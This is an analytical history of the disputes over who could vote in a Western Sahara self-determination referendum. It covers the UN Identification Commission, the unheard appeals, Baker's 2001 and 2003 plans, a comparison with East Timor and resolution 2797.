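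Nomadic life supports Morocco's interpretation. A census counts only the people present, and herders who followed the rain might have been in Mauritania, Algeria or Morocco in 1974. Few of them had papers, so a rule that relied on Spanish documents would have favoured people who lived in towns or worked for the Spanish.

The colonial borders can support either side. Pelliconi, in *Spatial and Demographic Dimensions of Sovereignty in Western Sahara*, explains that Sahrawi communities crossed the desert without fixed boundaries until the European powers drew them. Morocco could argue that the census divided tribes along a line that had meant nothing to them. But the right to self-determination here belongs to the people of a colony, and without the Spanish border there would have been no colony and no referendum. Polisario compared Morocco's reading to letting the Masai of Kenya vote in a Tanzanian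 election because Masai also live in Tanzania.

The court's opinion rejected tribal allegiance as a ground for Moroccan sovereignty, but the judges did not have to decide which members of those tribes could vote. Pelliconi argues that the right to self-determination belongs to the Sahrawi people as a whole, not to the territory's current inhabitants. This is a good argument against including settlers, but it leaves open whether Ahmed, born in Morocco to a Sahrawi father, belongs to that people.

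The flight of refugees made the census count hard to check. Manby writes that around half of the native population fled, and puts the number of refugees at 40,000 by mid-1976 and 80,000 by the end of 1977. The earlier figure is about half of the roughly 74,000 people counted in the census. The later one exceeds the entire count, although many Sahrawis had stayed behind. Either Spain missed a great many people, or the camps also took in Sahrawis from outside the territory, or the refugee figure was too high. Polisario could not easily defend both the census and the larger refugee figure.

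Even so, Morocco's list is difficult to describe as an update. Morocco had a reasonable case that the census was incomplete, but adding 170,000 names to the 73,497 already counted would have more than tripled its size. Most of the people Morocco wanted to add lived under its rule, and Polisario assumed that they would vote as Morocco wished.

### The 1993 compromise

Pérez de Cuéllar's successor, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, tried to get both sides to agree on what the criteria meant and how applicants could prove they met them. His representative invited 38 tribal chiefs, 19 chosen by each side, to Geneva at the end of November 1992 to advise on identification. The meeting never took place because the two sides disagreed about the powers of some of the participants Morocco had chosen.

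In March 1993 the Security Council asked for a referendum by the end of the year. Boutros-Ghali visited the region from 31 May to 4 June and presented a compromise text on the two questions that divided the parties most, tribal links and oral testimony.

Sahrawi tribes divide into fractions and then into subfractions, which are smaller kin groups. The fifth criterion required membership of a tribe "belonging to the territory", but many tribes had members on both sides of the border. Polisario wanted subfraction membership to help people outside the territory qualify only if the census had counted most of the subfraction's members. Morocco wanted to include whole subfractions, however few of their members Spain had counted, and also some subfractions left outside the territory by what it considered unrepresentative borders.

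If Spain had counted 300 people in a subfraction of 1,000, Polisario's test would have barred the other 700 from qualifying through membership, while Morocco's would have let them qualify if they also met the other conditions. If Spain had counted 600, both tests would have allowed the remaining 400 to apply. Polisario's test thus ensured that people missing from the census could never outnumber those on it in any subfraction. Morocco's had no such limit, so a few people on the census could open the voter roll to a much larger group in Morocco.

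The compromise also allowed tribal chiefs to testify for applicants who had no documents. Polisario had resisted this because memories fail and either party could pressure the chiefs, some of whom lived under Moroccan control and some in Polisario's camps. Morocco answered that in a nomadic society a chief's word was as good as a document. Many people who met the second, fourth or fifth criterion could never have proved it without testimony, but relying on testimony meant that the result of an application could depend on which chief the officials believed.

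The United Nations' *Question of Western Sahara* (1993) reports that Morocco found the provisions on tribal links "unduly restrictive" but acquiesced in the text as it stood. Polisario found these provisions, and those on the choice of chiefs who would testify, "unduly permissive" and proposed amendments. But it accepted all five criteria and the use of oral testimony, both of which it had previously opposed.

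Polisario had made the larger concessions on paper. It had given up the principle that the census was the sole basis for the vote, so Ahmed and Brahim could now apply. It still contested how many people like them could do so, which depended on the test for subfractions.

Direct talks between the two sides in Laayoune in July 1993 did not settle the question. In 1994 the Security Council went ahead anyway, telling the commission in resolution 907 to identify voters on the basis of the compromise and to finish by 30 June (United Nations, 1994). The commission interviewed its first applicants that August, while the parties still disagreed about several tribal groupings.

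## Identifying voters and hearing appeals in Western Sahara, 1994 to 2000

The UN's Identification Commission had to see every applicant in person, and it held its first interviews on 28 August 1994. When it finished at the end of 1999, it had a provisional list of about 86,000 voters. Within two months it had also received more than 130,000 appeals, which it never heard.

### One applicant's path

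Ahmed, the invented applicant from southern Morocco, could qualify only through his father, who was born in Smara.

Ahmed first needed an application form. The commission distributed forms itself only in Mauritania. Elsewhere it left Morocco and Polisario to hand them out and submit them, so he applied through Moroccan officials. By the deadline in October 1994, Morocco had submitted about 181,000 applications, 100,000 of them from people living in Morocco, and Polisario had submitted 39,000. Theofilopoulou, who worked on the dispute in the UN's Department of Political Affairs from 1994 to 2004, gives these figures in *The United Nations and Western Sahara* (2006). She puts the applications from Mauritania at 10,000, which is probably too low, since the UN's total of 233,487 leaves about 13,500.

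The commission then summoned applicants by tribal group. At first it had eight centres, four in the Moroccan-controlled part of the territory and four in the refugee camps. It opened centres in southern Morocco only around the end of 1997, so Ahmed might have waited more than three years for an interview in his own region.

In the interview, as Human Rights Watch described it, two UN officials, an identification commissioner and a registration officer, questioned the applicant about the form and looked at any documents, preferably ones the Spanish authorities had issued. Two sheikhs, leaders of the applicant's tribal subfraction, then questioned him. One lived under Moroccan control and the other in Algeria. The tribes had elected these sheikhs in 1973, under Spanish rule, and the two sides agreed on a substitute for any who had died. Each sheikh stated under oath who the applicant was and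 whether he belonged to the subfraction.

Two observers from each side watched the interviews, along with one from the Organization of African Unity (OAU). They could not object during an interview but had 48 hours to do so in writing. Many of the OAU observers did not speak Arabic, the language of the interviews.

An applicant might have no Spanish papers because his father left the territory before he was born. If the sheikh from the Moroccan side remembered the father and the sheikh from the refugee camps did not, the UN commissioner had to decide which of them to believe, and a legal committee reviewed the decision. The applicant went home with a receipt but no answer, because the commission announced no decisions until it published its list.

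The first part of the voter list came out on 15 July 1999, and Ahmed was not on it. He had six weeks to appeal, and he did so by naming an elderly cousin of his father's as a new witness. The commission recorded the appeal in its computer system and did nothing more with it.

### How one missing sheikh could stop the work

Morocco and Polisario distrusted each other and, to a lesser extent, the UN mission, so the commission had both sides take part in every interview, wherever it took place. Every week the UN flew Polisario's sheikhs and observers to the Moroccan-controlled towns and Morocco's to the camps near Tindouf.

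Requiring both sides to attend protected each from decisions made in its absence, but it also let either side halt the interviews by keeping its people at home, even without a credible reason. Some absences were innocent, as when the centre in Laayoune closed for three days because sheikhs were ill. Theofilopoulou writes that both sides found reasons to slow the work down, usually the absence of a sheikh or representative.

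Disagreements about other matters also stopped the interviews. In June 1995 Polisario withdrew after a Moroccan military court sentenced eight young men to between 15 and 20 years in prison for demonstrating peacefully in Laayoune. In July King Hassan reduced the sentences to one year.

The longest stoppage concerned three sets of subfractions, coded H41, H61 and J51/52 in UN documents. Spain had counted very few of their members in 1974, but tens of thousands of people in Morocco applied as members. These were the groups that the 1993 compromise on subfractions had left in dispute. Polisario refused to take part in identifying them, and work stopped in the second half of 1995.

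By then the commission had interviewed 60,112 people in about sixteen months. At that pace it would have needed roughly five years to see all 233,000 applicants. In May 1996 Boutros-Ghali suspended identification and withdrew most of the civilian staff.

### Was the process fair?

Frank Ruddy, a former deputy chairman of the commission, made the first detailed public criticism of the operation in January 1995, when he told the US Congress that the mission was badly run and that Morocco was obstructing it. UN inspectors confirmed some inefficiency and waste but found no evidence of mismanagement. In October the UN's Decolonization Committee voted 38 to 32 not to hear Ruddy.

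Human Rights Watch visited Laayoune and Tindouf in August 1995 and published its findings that October. Its most serious charge was that Morocco could leave out Sahrawis it expected to vote for independence, because it handled the application forms in the area it controlled. The UN had no way of knowing who had been left out. People could in principle apply directly to the UN, but Moroccan security forces in Laayoune routinely kept them from reaching the mission's offices.

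Applicants in the Moroccan-controlled area came to their interviews in Moroccan vans, and officials sometimes confiscated their receipts afterwards. Human Rights Watch also reported that Moroccan observers signalled to sheikhs how to answer and that some senior UN staff had pressed commission members to break their own procedures. Journalists and independent organisations could watch for only thirty minutes.

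Members of the commission said that many applicants from Morocco had no documents, did not know how the tribes were organised and had memorised their answers. Mohammed Fadel, a sheikh from the camps, said that 813 people presented themselves as members of his tribe at a session in Boujdour. He recognised nine, while the Moroccan side's sheikh said he knew them all. Fadel belonged to one of the two sides, so his count is weak evidence by itself, but it shows how much two sworn witnesses could disagree.

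The UN inspectors had already answered two of these charges when they investigated Ruddy's complaints. They wrote that people whom the police had turned away could apply later, because the mission had decided to accept individual applications after the deadline. This answer is weak, since applicants would have had to get past the same police. The inspectors also wrote that the loss of a receipt would not let an impostor vote, because the commission kept every applicant's photograph and fingerprints. This is a good answer to the concern about impersonation, but Human Rights Watch said that people whose receipts had been taken might be too frightened to come forward again.

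A Security Council mission in June 1995 concluded that the commission was doing a credible job. Human Rights Watch objected that the mission's report dealt mainly with delays and barely touched on fairness. A 1996 article from MERIP, which publishes a magazine on the Middle East, repeats most of the charges, but it draws on interviews from the same places in the same month, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

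Theofilopoulou considers Polisario the more obstructive side until 1996, whereas Human Rights Watch mainly blames Morocco. They may be measuring different things, because Polisario stopped the interviews more often, while Morocco had more control over who attended and what they felt free to say.

The commission rejected 96 percent of the applicants from the contested groupings, so it did not simply approve the people Morocco sent, whatever pressure its members were under. But no one knows how many Sahrawis never received a form.

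### The Houston Agreements

Kofi Annan became Secretary-General in January 1997 and asked James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to find out whether the plan could still work. Baker brought the two sides together in London, Lisbon and Houston. By September they had reached agreement on troop confinement, refugee return, prisoners and a code of conduct for the campaign.

The hardest issue was the contested groupings, H41, H61 and J51/52. Both sides promised not to sponsor any of their members for identification, directly or indirectly, except people on the 1974 census and their immediate families. But they would not actively prevent other members from presenting themselves, and the commission would interview anyone who did.

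Each side could see this as a success. Polisario had stopped Morocco from presenting tens of thousands of applicants, and Morocco had ensured that the same people could still come forward on their own. Applying the text required distinguishing sponsored applicants from volunteers, which is very hard where one government controls the roads and the police.

Interviews resumed on 3 December 1997. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Situation Concerning Western Sahara*, from January 1998, the commission called about 830 people from the contested groupings who were on the census or closely related to someone on it. On the same days, 3,927 people whom it had not called arrived at the Laayoune centre and 495 in the Tindouf area. Another 8,613 came to Laayoune over the following days, making nearly sixteen uninvited applicants for every invited one.

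Polisario protested that Morocco had broken the agreement. Theofilopoulou reports strong evidence that Moroccan authorities provided the transport, though the head of the UN mission thought it impossible to establish whether Morocco had sponsored any particular person. She adds that everyone on Baker's team had expected Morocco to send applicants by the busload.

Elsewhere, the commission interviewed 13,227 people in the first five and a half weeks, about three times the earlier weekly rate. It agreed to open centres at El Kelaa des Sraghna and Sidi Kacem, far north of the territory, because more than 10,000 applicants from uncontested tribes lived there. It finished identifying everyone outside the three groupings on 3 September 1998.

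About 65,000 applicants from those groupings remained. In October 1998 Annan proposed a package under which the commission would interview any of them who came forward individually, while it began hearing appeals from everyone else. Polisario accepted in November. Morocco asked for clarifications, questioned whether the two stages should overlap, and accepted in principle only in March 1999, after the UN agreed to adjust the text. The last round of interviews ran from 15 June to the end of December.

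### The results

| | Uncontested groups | H41, H61 and J51/52 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 147,249 | 51,220 | 198,469 |
| Accepted | 84,251 | 2,130 | 86,381 |
| Share accepted | 57.2% | 4.2% | 43.5% |
| Rejected | 62,998 | 49,090 | 112,088 |

The numbers of people interviewed and accepted, in the first two columns, come from MINURSO's *History*, and the other figures are calculated from them. Theofilopoulou gives the total accepted as 86,386, five more than the sum of the two parts. Her timeline gives 86,368, probably because the last two digits were swapped.

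The list had about 13,000 more names than the census, which had counted 73,497 people. Although Polisario had lost the argument over the criteria, the list was far closer to the electorate it had wanted than to the one Morocco had asked for. The criteria let people like Ahmed apply, but those applicants still had to convince a UN official, and the sheikh from the camps was unlikely to help them.

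Morocco said it was astonished at the result for the contested groupings and accused Polisario of hindering Saharans' right to vote. The procedure may have been too strict for these groupings. Few of their members had been in the territory in 1974, so few sheikhs or neighbours from there could vouch for the rest, and a true claim without papers would be hard to tell from a false one. But before the last round began, an internal UN analysis had predicted that the 65,000 would yield no more than a few thousand voters, and the outcome was at the low end of what UN staff expected.

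### How each side changed its mind about speed

Until 1996 Morocco was generally keen to continue the interviews. It had submitted more than four times as many applications as Polisario and hoped to win the referendum by numbers. Polisario feared that the commission would accept most of Morocco's applications and repeatedly interrupted the process.

Under the Houston Agreements both sides received partial results, and their behaviour reversed. Polisario could see that the commission was rejecting Moroccan applicants in large numbers, so it cooperated and agreed to almost everything the UN proposed. Theofilopoulou says that Polisario lost nothing by these concessions. Morocco now had reason to fear the voter list. In spring 1998 it refused to take part in identifying 603 people from the contested groupings who lived in the Tindouf area and Mauritania. According to a United Nations working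 paper, all 603 were on the 1974 census, which gave them the strongest possible claim under the rules. The Houston text also expressly entitled them to an interview.

At the same time, Morocco insisted that the commission interview all 65,000 contested applicants. This let it delay the vote while demanding more democracy. The demand was hard for the UN to refuse because turning people away unheard might have excluded some who qualified, which was the reason Annan gave for interviewing them.

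Both sides also changed their views on negotiation. Polisario had wanted direct talks with Morocco for years, and the UN quietly hoped the talks would lead to an outcome between integration and independence. By 2000 Polisario expected to win the vote and would discuss only the referendum, while Morocco, which had long said there was nothing to discuss, was looking for an alternative to the vote.

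### The appeals

The commission received about 79,000 appeals against the first part of the list, 16,000 more than the number of people it had rejected. Nearly everyone rejected had appealed, and many of the other appeals were presumably objections to names on the list.

The second part came out on 17 January 2000 and brought another 54,889. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the situation concerning Western Sahara* (2000), published that May, breaks them down:

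| Where people filed | Against exclusion | Against inclusion | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Sahara | 12,650 | 272 | 23.5% |
| Morocco | 40,225 | 1,094 | 75.3% |
| Tindouf area | 422 | 77 | 0.9% |
| Mauritania | 119 | 30 | 0.3% |
| Total | 53,327 | 1,562 | 100% |

Twenty-two people filed all 1,562 appeals against inclusion on the list, which had only 2,130 names. The 53,327 appeals against exclusion outnumber the 49,090 people the commission had rejected, so some appeals must have been duplicates or have come from applicants who had never appeared for an interview.

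Human Rights Watch had warned in 1995 that the appeals could repeat the whole identification process, because the commission was not going to give reasons for its rejections and applicants would not know what they had failed to prove.

How many appeals were heard would depend on what counted as grounds for appeal. Most appellants named witnesses who would supposedly supply new facts. Morocco held that naming such a witness was enough for a hearing. Polisario and Algeria wanted a strict reading that would have dismissed many appeals without a hearing. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Secretary-General on the Situation Concerning Western Sahara* (December 1999) called the two interpretations radically opposed and reported no sign that either side would change its position.

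Even a small share of successful appeals could have changed the result. There were about 116,000 appeals against exclusion, if nearly everyone rejected in the first round appealed. Had one in ten succeeded, the list would have grown by about 11,600 names. If all of these people had voted for Morocco and everyone on the list had taken part, they could have overturned a vote of up to 56.7 percent for independence among those already listed.

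### Why the UN stopped

In December 1999 Annan told the Security Council that there was little chance of a vote before 2002, or even later. In February 2000 he declared the timetable "no longer valid", a spokeswoman said in the United Nations' *Daily Briefing of Office of Spokesman for Secretary-General* (2000). He could no longer set any date with certainty, so he asked Baker to explore other ways to resolve the dispute. The Security Council supported this at the end of the month.

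Annan's reports gave several reasons. Hearing so many appeals would strain the commission and require more staff, and the two sides disagreed about which appeals it should hear. Even a completed vote might not resolve the dispute, because the plan had no means of enforcing the result if the loser rejected it.

The commission interviewed 198,469 people in about 31 months of work, not counting long interruptions. At that rate, hearing 134,000 appeals would have taken 21 months, or about 14 months at its 1998 pace. Hearings with witnesses might have gone more slowly than interviews, but a strict reading of the rules would have reduced the number of hearings. Annan's estimate of 2002 was therefore reasonable. It meant a delay of about two years, which was short compared with the twelve that had passed since both sides accepted the plan.

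In spring 2000 the commission's staff met five times in Agadir to plan the appeals and held mock hearings at four centres. The 1990 plan gave the Secretary-General the power to authorise the final list of voters, so he arguably could have settled the dispute over admissibility himself. At one of Baker's later meetings that year, according to a United Nations report, Polisario offered to discuss the appeals procedures immediately.

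All this suggests that the UN could have heard the appeals if both sides had let it. The history of the decision also supports this view. Boutros-Ghali told the Security Council in December 1995 that he had never expected the referendum to take place. He had hoped that the numbers from identification would push the two sides into negotiating. When Annan's staff reviewed the mission in early 1997, they considered four options and immediately chose to put the plan aside and seek a "third solution" between independence and integration. Baker went ahead with the plan only because both sides insisted on it. By autumn 2000 he had concluded that Morocco did not want the appeals to proceed, and he used the prospect of starting them to press Morocco for an offer of autonomy.

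Theofilopoulou assisted Baker, so she has a reason to present his approach favourably, but this part of her account reads more like an admission than a defence. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the number of appeals stopped the referendum, because she thinks the UN went wrong much earlier, by answering each deadlock with a technical fix when the real problem was that both sides were determined to win.

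The decision was mainly political, but not arbitrary. The vote would have given everything to one side, and Morocco, which now expected to lose, had an army in the territory. In 1995 the Moroccan official who dealt with the UN mission had told Human Rights Watch, "The Sahara will remain Moroccan until the end of time." The Security Council had set up the mission under the part of the UN Charter that requires the consent of the parties, and no member was proposing to send troops to remove Morocco's army.

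Polisario still had a fair complaint. It had accepted wider eligibility criteria than it wanted, sat through interviews with tens of thousands of people it regarded as Moroccans, and seen the plan set aside just when the voter list favoured it. If the UN had finished the list, Morocco would have had to accept the vote or refuse it openly. By stopping at the appeals, the UN spared Morocco that choice and rewarded it for the large number of rejected applicants who appealed.

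At a meeting in Berlin in September 2000, Morocco offered talks on a solution that respected its sovereignty, but Polisario refused. The Identification Commission formally closed in 2004 and sent its files to Geneva, according to MINURSO's *Background*.

### East Timor, the same summer

The UN began registering East Timor's voters on 16 July 1999, a day after it published the first part of the voter list for Western Sahara. In about three weeks it registered 451,792 people at centres in East Timor and abroad, roughly a hundred times as many per week as the commission in Western Sahara interviewed during the periods when it was working. East Timor voted on 30 August, four days after the deadline for the first appeals in Western Sahara.

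Indonesia and Portugal had already set the short eligibility rule for East Timor, based on birth, parentage and marriage, in their agreement of 5 May 1999, so the UN did not have to negotiate it. The minimum age was 17. Applicants without papers could rely on a sworn statement and did not need a representative of either side to identify them. Both governments could send observers, but centres could operate without them.

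Disputes went to an Electoral Commission of three foreign experts, whose decisions were final. The UN displayed the lists for a few days and did not allow a second round of evidence. The agreement set the vote for 8 August, but the UN postponed it twice, partly because militias opposed to independence were attacking people. Registration caused little delay.

East Timor's registration process was so quick that it must have let in some people who did not qualify, since officials had little time to check sworn statements. But independence won by 344,580 votes to 94,388, or 78.5 percent of the vote, so it would have taken hundreds of thousands of errors to change the result. Officials could not have known the margin beforehand, and the same method would have been riskier in a close vote.

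The UN could not simply have copied East Timor's method in Western Sahara. Most East Timorese were farmers who lived near where they were born, and a village chief or priest could confirm who they were. Many Sahrawis had been nomads, and the war had divided them between two authorities that wanted opposite results. Accepting sworn statements from chiefs under Moroccan control would have let in the applicants Polisario feared most. Birthplace would still have been easier to test than membership of a subfraction, though using it would have excluded Sahrawis born while their families were across the border.

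The political difference was probably more important. President B. J. Habibie of Indonesia had himself offered East Timor a choice, wanted a quick answer, and accepted an electorate that excluded most Indonesian migrants, whereas Morocco never accepted a voter list that might have made it lose the referendum.

East Timor's agreement did no more than Western Sahara's to make the loser comply. After the result, militias backed by the Indonesian army killed more than a thousand people, burned most of the towns and drove much of the population from their homes. Under heavy international pressure, Indonesia then let in an Australian-led force. Annan visited East Timor in February 2000 and met the families of UN staff who had died in the violence. On the day he left, his spokeswoman announced that the timetable for Western Sahara was no longer valid.

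Polisario could see that an Australian-led force had secured the result of East Timor's independence vote. According to Theofilopoulou, it asked Spain, Belgium and Italy whether they would lead a similar force in Western Sahara, and all three refused.

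## Proposed electorates for Western Sahara since 2000

After putting the appeals aside, the UN still had a provisional list of about 86,000 Sahrawi voters, which its envoy, James Baker, used in his 2001 and 2003 peace plans. Under both plans, the Sahrawis on the list would have elected at least part of a temporary government, but Moroccan settlers, who had no vote under the 1988 plan, would have helped to decide the territory's final status.

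### Baker's Framework Agreement of 2001

In Berlin in September 2000, Morocco offered to discuss giving the territory some powers of its own. Theofilopoulou reports that Morocco had still not offered enough in writing by April 2001, so Baker wrote a draft himself, which King Mohammed VI approved. Local bodies would run taxation, policing, schools, mining and fisheries. Morocco would keep defence, foreign relations and the power to stop any attempt at secession. A referendum on the territory's status would follow within five years, but the draft did not specify the options.

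The draft, which the United Nations published that June, set a different electorate for each of its three votes. People on the provisional list would elect the executive, and only they could stand for it. Nobody could join the list by appealing. The assembly's wider electorate included adults who had lived in the territory continuously since 31 October 1998, and refugees on the repatriation list that UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, had drawn up by 31 October 2000. For the final referendum, a voter needed only to have lived in the territory throughout the previous year.

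Baker expected a Polisario candidate to win the executive, and hoped this would give the movement a chance to show that it could govern. But after four years the assembly would choose the executive, and settlers could vote for the assembly.

The one-year rule was looser than the three years' residence that France had required in New Caledonia in 1987. It also disadvantaged refugees, who could vote only if they had returned at least a year before the referendum, to a territory that Moroccan troops still controlled. Morocco could have kept adding voters by moving people in until then.

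Algeria, which supports Polisario, objected that Baker had written of the "population" of Western Sahara and not of the Sahrawi people, who alone held the right to self-determination. It added that the one-year rule would erase the distinction between the two peoples that the UN had spent years trying to draw. That is a fair description of the effect, since the results of five years of interviews would have been used only to decide who could elect one official for one term.

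Morocco accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations. Its UN ambassador, Mohamed Bennouna, said the draft guaranteed Moroccan sovereignty over the "Saharan provinces", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Morocco accepts UN plan for W Sahara* (2001). Polisario's leader refused to keep a copy. That autumn Algeria's president told Baker that Algeria and Polisario would be willing to discuss dividing the territory, but Morocco's king refused.

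In February 2002 Annan offered the Security Council four options that did not require both sides' consent. The Council could carry out the original plan, impose a revised version of Baker's draft, divide the territory or close the mission. It could not agree on any of them and asked Baker for another proposal.

### The Peace Plan of 2003

Baker presented the new plan in January 2003. The *Report of the UN Secretary-General on the situation concerning Western Sahara* (2003) contains its full text and the parties' replies. This time, adults on the provisional list or the repatriation list would elect both the executive and the assembly. Settlers would have no part in choosing the temporary government.

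The final referendum, four to five years after the plan took effect, would add a third group of voters, people who had lived in the territory continuously since 30 December 1999. They would have to prove their residence with documents or the testimony of at least three credible people. The UN's decisions on who could vote would not be open to appeal.

The table applies both plans to three invented Sahrawis from the earlier sections and two invented settlers. Nadjat turned 18 in 1995, too late for the provisional list, because the commission identified only people who were at least 18 by the end of 1993.

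| | 2001: executive | 2001: assembly | 2001: final referendum | 2003: temporary government | 2003: final referendum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salek, a refugee on the provisional list | Yes | Yes | After a year back in the territory | Yes | Yes |
| Nadjat, his daughter, on the repatriation list only | No | Yes | After a year back in the territory | Yes | Yes |
| Ahmed, in southern Morocco, his appeal unheard | No | No | After a year in the territory | No | No |
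| Youssef, a Moroccan who moved to Laayoune in 1990 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Karim, a Moroccan who moved there in 2001 | No | No | Yes | No | No |

In his 2003 referendum plan, James Baker stopped trying to settle who was Sahrawi. He gave the vote to people the Identification Commission had already approved and used residence to decide who else could vote. Someone whose father was born in the territory could therefore be excluded, while a resident with no family connection to it could vote. Kofi Annan's report called the voters "bona fide residents", although the plan's title referred to the people of Western Sahara.

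### How many settlers?

Neither plan gave a figure for the settlers. In its reply to the 2003 plan, Polisario said they would outnumber the 86,425 Sahrawis on the list by four or five to one, or about 346,000 to 432,000 settlers with a vote. That is too high, since Morocco's 2004 census found only some 400,000 people of all ages in the territory, Sahrawis included. Polisario seems to have added up the people Morocco had put forward for identification since 1991 and the appeals that followed, which must have counted many people more than once.

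Manby's more recent ratio of four settlers to each descendant of the Sahrawis who stayed gives a lower figure. Polisario's camps housed at least half of the Sahrawi people, according to MERIP's *Behind the Baker Plan for Western Sahara* (2003). If half of the people on the list, about 43,000, still lived in the territory, that ratio implies roughly 170,000 adult settlers. The 2003 plan would probably have excluded some of them, because they had arrived after 1999. The 2001 plan would have let them all vote, along with anyone else Morocco moved in until a year before the referendum.

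If every Sahrawi on the list voted for independence and there were *r* settlers for each of them, independence would need more than (*r* − 1) / (2*r*) of the settlers' votes. That share is 25 percent with two settlers per Sahrawi, about the ratio the lower estimate implies, and 37.5 or 40 percent with Polisario's four or five. Votes from younger refugees such as Nadjat would reduce the share a little.

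An article that MERIP published before Polisario accepted the plan concluded that settlers' votes would make a Moroccan victory certain. Morocco had a large numerical advantage, but its victory would have been certain only if nearly all the settlers voted the same way, and nobody had asked them how they would vote. Some might have preferred a small state with phosphates and rich fishing grounds, especially after four years of living under its government. But it seems unlikely that a quarter of them would have voted to leave Morocco unless they were sure that an independent state would let them stay.

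### Why Polisario said yes

Polisario at first rejected the plan. In its reply of March 2003, it called the electorate unfair and warned that identifying residents would start another endless dispute, since Morocco would supply both the witnesses and the documents. The plan also did not forbid Morocco from moving in more people before the referendum. Polisario feared above all that refugees would go home and be trapped there if the process stalled. Algeria shared this fear and wanted the UN to identify the residents before any refugees returned.

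Polisario proposed instead that the UN hear all the appeals, with or without the sheikhs, and then hold the original referendum. In 1999 Polisario had wanted to dismiss many of those appeals without a hearing. Annan thought Morocco would never agree to the new proposal, and he was probably right.

On 6 July 2003 Polisario told the UN that it accepted the plan after all. MERIP reports that this followed heavy pressure from Algeria and Spain. Polisario depended on Algeria for its camps' land and supplies, so it could hardly refuse. The refugees were also restless after twelve years of ceasefire with no vote, and their leaders needed to show them some progress.

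Polisario also had a tactical reason to accept the plan. Morocco had expected Polisario to refuse and had been lobbying against the plan. Once Polisario accepted, Morocco was the only side opposing a proposal by a former US secretary of state.

The plan offered Polisario more than the 2001 draft had. Only Sahrawis would elect the temporary government, refugees could vote without a year's residence, and nobody who moved to the territory after 1999 could vote at all. Polisario's diplomats still called the electorate for the final referendum unacceptable and said they would negotiate it later. Polisario therefore accepted the plan only in part, and might have contested the roll again had the plan gone ahead.

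### Why Morocco said no

Morocco's refusal is more surprising, since the proposed electorate favoured Morocco. Its main objection was that independence would be on the ballot. Annan pointed out that Morocco had accepted that option for years under the original plan, which had a much less favourable electorate.

He and Baker offered to add a third option, continued autonomy, with a run-off if no option won a majority. If autonomy won, all genuine adult residents would elect the territory's government from then on, and the Sahrawis would lose their separate vote. Morocco objected that a third option would split the votes of people who wanted integration. This argument was weak because those voters could have united in the run-off behind whichever option survived.

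Morocco also objected that the temporary electorate would let a minority of the population choose the government of the majority. This was true, and the loyalists in New Caledonia made a similar complaint about the provincial roll. Morocco wanted every resident to vote and thought it arbitrary to include only those who had lived in the territory since 30 December 1999. It distrusted the repatriation list, which it believed UNHCR had compiled from refugees' statements about their relatives without a proper census.

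Behind these objections was probably a simpler one, that the plan would have put Polisario, or people close to it, in charge of police, schools and the budget for four years and let them campaign for independence. The Moroccan government considered the question of sovereignty closed, so no electorate could have made that risk acceptable to it. MERIP adds that Morocco did not want to give the Sahrawis real economic and judicial powers.

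The Security Council unanimously supported the plan on 31 July 2003, but only "on the basis of agreement between the two parties", which in effect gave Morocco a veto. Morocco's counterproposal that December offered autonomy but no vote on independence. Morocco rejected Baker's plan in April 2004, and Baker resigned in June. By October, Annan reported that there was no agreement on how to break the deadlock, according to UN News' *Annan reports stalemate on Western Sahara dispute* (2004).

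### The two proposals of 2007

In April 2007 both sides sent the UN proposals of their own, a day apart.

| | Morocco | Polisario |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether to approve a negotiated autonomy statute | Independence, integration or self-government |
| Voters | The "populations concerned" | The people of Western Sahara |
| Left vague | Whether settlers, refugees and Sahrawis in Morocco all belong to those populations | Which list would identify that people |

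In New Caledonia, the phrase "populations concerned" had justified a restricted roll. Morocco almost certainly used the phrase to mean a much wider electorate. In its 2003 reply to Baker, it had said that it was fair and democratic for all residents to take part. Its 2007 proposal also promised Sahrawis outside the territory a leading role in the region's institutions, so Morocco may have intended the refugees to vote too. But the proposal set no date, no length of residence and no test for Sahrawis abroad.

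Morocco's proposal defined the electorate for the regional parliament more precisely than the electorate for the referendum. Sahrawi tribes would elect some members of the parliament, and all the region's inhabitants would elect the others. Morocco was thus willing to treat Sahrawis as a separate electorate for some seats in a parliament within Morocco, but not for a vote on whether the territory should belong to Morocco.

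Morocco did not explain what would happen if the voters said no. In 2003 it had called this outcome unlikely and said that the two sides would resume negotiations, which would have left the territory under Moroccan control in the meantime. A yes vote might not have been enough, because Morocco promised to write the statute into its constitution, and constitutional amendments there ordinarily need a national referendum. The rest of the country could therefore have made the final decision, as in Bougainville.

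Polisario took its three options from the Baker plan but did not say whether it would also use the plan's electorate. It had called that electorate unacceptable four years earlier, so it presumably wanted a roll of Sahrawis based on the provisional list and perhaps the appeals. It did not say how Sahrawis who had grown up since 1993 would get on the roll.

The proposal did make an offer to the settlers. If independence won, Moroccans living legally in the territory could apply for Sahrawi nationality and take part in its political life, so they could have become citizens of a state they had no vote on creating. This was close to the reverse of Scotland's plan, which offered citizenship to Scots abroad who could not vote in the referendum. The offer to the settlers was probably sensible, since they would have had strong reason to resist the result if they expected to be expelled. But they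 would have had to trust a government that did not yet exist to keep the promise.

The Security Council called for negotiations without preconditions, and many rounds of talks followed. The talks did not reach the stage of drawing up a voter roll because the two sides never agreed on whether independence would be on the ballot.

In October 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on trade and fisheries agreements with Morocco that covered Western Sahara. EU officials had consulted people in the territory and treated the result as sufficient consent. The court found that most of the territory's current population did not belong to the people who hold the right to self-determination, most of whom now lived elsewhere. The ruling concerned consent to treaties and did not establish a voter roll, but its reasoning is a strong argument against a vote of current residents alone.

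### Resolution 2797

The United States recognised Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara in December 2020, weeks after the ceasefire broke down, and Spain, France and Britain later backed Morocco's autonomy plan to varying degrees. On 31 October 2025 the Security Council adopted resolution 2797, which the United States had drafted. It took that plan as the basis for negotiations and renewed the UN mission for a year. Eleven members voted for it, Russia, China and Pakistan abstained, and Algeria did not vote.

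The resolution still called for a solution that provides for the self-determination of the people of Western Sahara, but did not define that people or specify how they should express their wishes. Morocco could therefore argue that self-determination now meant autonomy approved by the populations concerned, while Polisario could argue that no agreement between governments could replace the consent of the Sahrawis.

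One possible compromise would be to let only Sahrawis vote on whether to accept an autonomy statute. Morocco would avoid having independence on the ballot, and Polisario would avoid being outvoted by settlers. But each would also lose what it cares about most, because Sahrawis could reject the statute, and rejecting it would not give them independence.

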